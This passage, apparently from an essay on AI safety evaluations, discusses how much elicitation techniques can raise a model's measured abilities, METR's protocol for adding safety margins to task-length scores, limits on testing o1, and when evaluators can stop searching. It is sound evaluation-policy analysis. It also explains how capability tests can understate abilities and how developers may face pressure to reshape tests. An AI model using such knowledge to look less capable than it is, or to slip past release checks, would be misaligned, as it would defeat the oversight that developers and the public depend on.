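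Later work has not produced much firmer numbers. UK AISI cites research that found improvements equivalent to using five to twenty times the training compute, which agrees with the earlier estimate. Eli and Joel tried to project future gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, but they say their analysis contains a lot of guesswork.

Even a modest gain weakens rules based on training compute. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most regulated group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ is well below that threshold, but a technique with a gain of 5 would let it perform some tasks as well as a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵.

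METR (2024) measured gains directly on 195 programming, research and question-answering tasks. With simple scaffolding, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, and OpenAI's June 2023 version, which had received further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase could be due to chance.

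The first gain may be overstated, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and the second may be understated, because METR lacked full access to the parameters and left many known techniques untried. The results still suggest that most of the easy improvement comes from competent training in following instructions, and that a model without this training is a poor subject for a safety test. Careless scaffolding can also hide ability, since two ready-made agent programs from the internet did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

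### A worked margin

METR's example protocol shows how to turn such gains into a margin. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, from 1 to 4 minutes at level 0 up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6. Each level covers tasks four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the model's average success rates at all the levels to get a total L, and converts it into a length of task in hours:

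H = 4ᴸ / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the tasks at the seven levels. These rates add up to 3.34, so H is about 1.7 hours.

Suppose the company decided before testing that a score of 4 hours would be too dangerous for release. To allow for later improvement, the evaluator could add METR's measured gains to the model's success rate at each level where it already has some success, capping the result at 100%.

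| Assumed later gain | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 1.7 hours |
| 8 percentage points, as from METR's own improvements | 3.64 | 2.6 hours |
| 25 percentage points, as from OpenAI's training of GPT-4 | 4.10 | 4.9 hours |

The model stays under the threshold with the smaller gain but not with the larger one. If the model has already had OpenAI-style training, the smaller gain is the better guess, though it comes from different tasks and relies on nobody inventing a technique as important as chain of thought.

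The margin should also start from the top of the confidence interval. If the score could plausibly be as high as 2.4 hours, the same proportional increase as in the second row takes it to 3.6 hours, just below the limit. METR was more cautious in 2024, saying only that a score under 1 hour made a catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer then used four times as much computation. This model would not meet that standard, and leading models have long scored above 1 hour.

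Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company has since rewritten, used a simpler margin. Davidson and colleagues report that a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met a threshold if it passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures on a task.

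A margin is a forecast, and METR proposes checking it later. Another team would try to improve the model's score substantially, and the evaluator would compare the prediction with the performance of later systems built on the model. If users get more out of the model than the margin allowed, the next margin should be larger.

### When to stop looking

Evaluators can always keep searching for better elicitation, so they can't rule out that some technique would work. METR instead asks the more practical question of whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to do so. This is useful, but it reflects the evaluators' knowledge as much as the model's ability. OpenAI's researchers could honestly have made the same declaration about GPT-3's arithmetic in May 2020.

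In 2024 METR had only about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models, which had special training in reasoning. Small changes to the scaffolding were still improving results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. That was the right conclusion from the evidence, but it is difficult for a company with a release date to act on. The case also suggests that outside evaluators need earlier access and more time, since a new kind of model may fail in ways that fixes for earlier models don't address.

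One participant in an online debate asked why anyone was sure that effective tests could exist even in principle. If "effective" means proving that no technique will ever bring out an ability, no such test can exist. But a test can support a claim limited to a stated amount of effort, such as "Ten skilled people with full access failed for a month." From that, a company can infer something about what a lone amateur will manage in a weekend, and much less about what a government might do in two years.

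Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the computing cost of training GPT-4, so a $3 million test would have added 6% to that. A small developer could find the same sum too expensive, and no developer can afford to test every ability a model might have, so the money has to go to testing the few that could do the most damage.

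The most serious objection is that treating test results as a lower bound on a model's ability can justify any delay. An opponent of release can say, as GPT-3's enthusiasts could, that nobody has found the right prompt yet, however many tests the model fails. The remedy is again to state in advance what evidence would be enough, which for a company means setting the threshold, the margin and the acceptable risk before anyone sees the score.

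In METR's example of an acceptable risk, a laboratory may have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its whole existence, so the next few models may have to stay below 0.1%. An evaluator who starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to have a dangerous ability would need 20 independent failures to bring that below 0.1% if each attempt had a 30% chance of revealing the ability, and 135 if the chance was 5%. This threshold is stricter than necessary, because a model with a dangerous ability won't always cause a catastrophe. Truly independent attempts are also hard to get. But the number of failures required is finite, so a company can meet the requirement or show why it is too strict.

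Setting the rules beforehand also restrains companies that want to release a model. Ganguli and colleagues describe strong economic and scientific incentives to deploy models whose abilities are still uncertain, as well as the prestige of being first. METR warns that a developer whose model crosses a threshold will be under pressure to design new tests that give the result it wants. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR notes in its resource guide that evaluators may mistake real failures for spurious ones, and a model may score well because it memorised the solutions. If a company holds back a harmless model because of such an overestimate, people lose the model's benefits.

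The size of the margin depends partly on whether the company can restrict the model after release. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers who monitor how customers use a model can restrict it when someone finds a dangerous technique, and so may need a smaller safety buffer. This works only while the model stays on the company's own computers. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can't take them back, and the margin has to cover every technique anyone might invent for as long as people keep copies.
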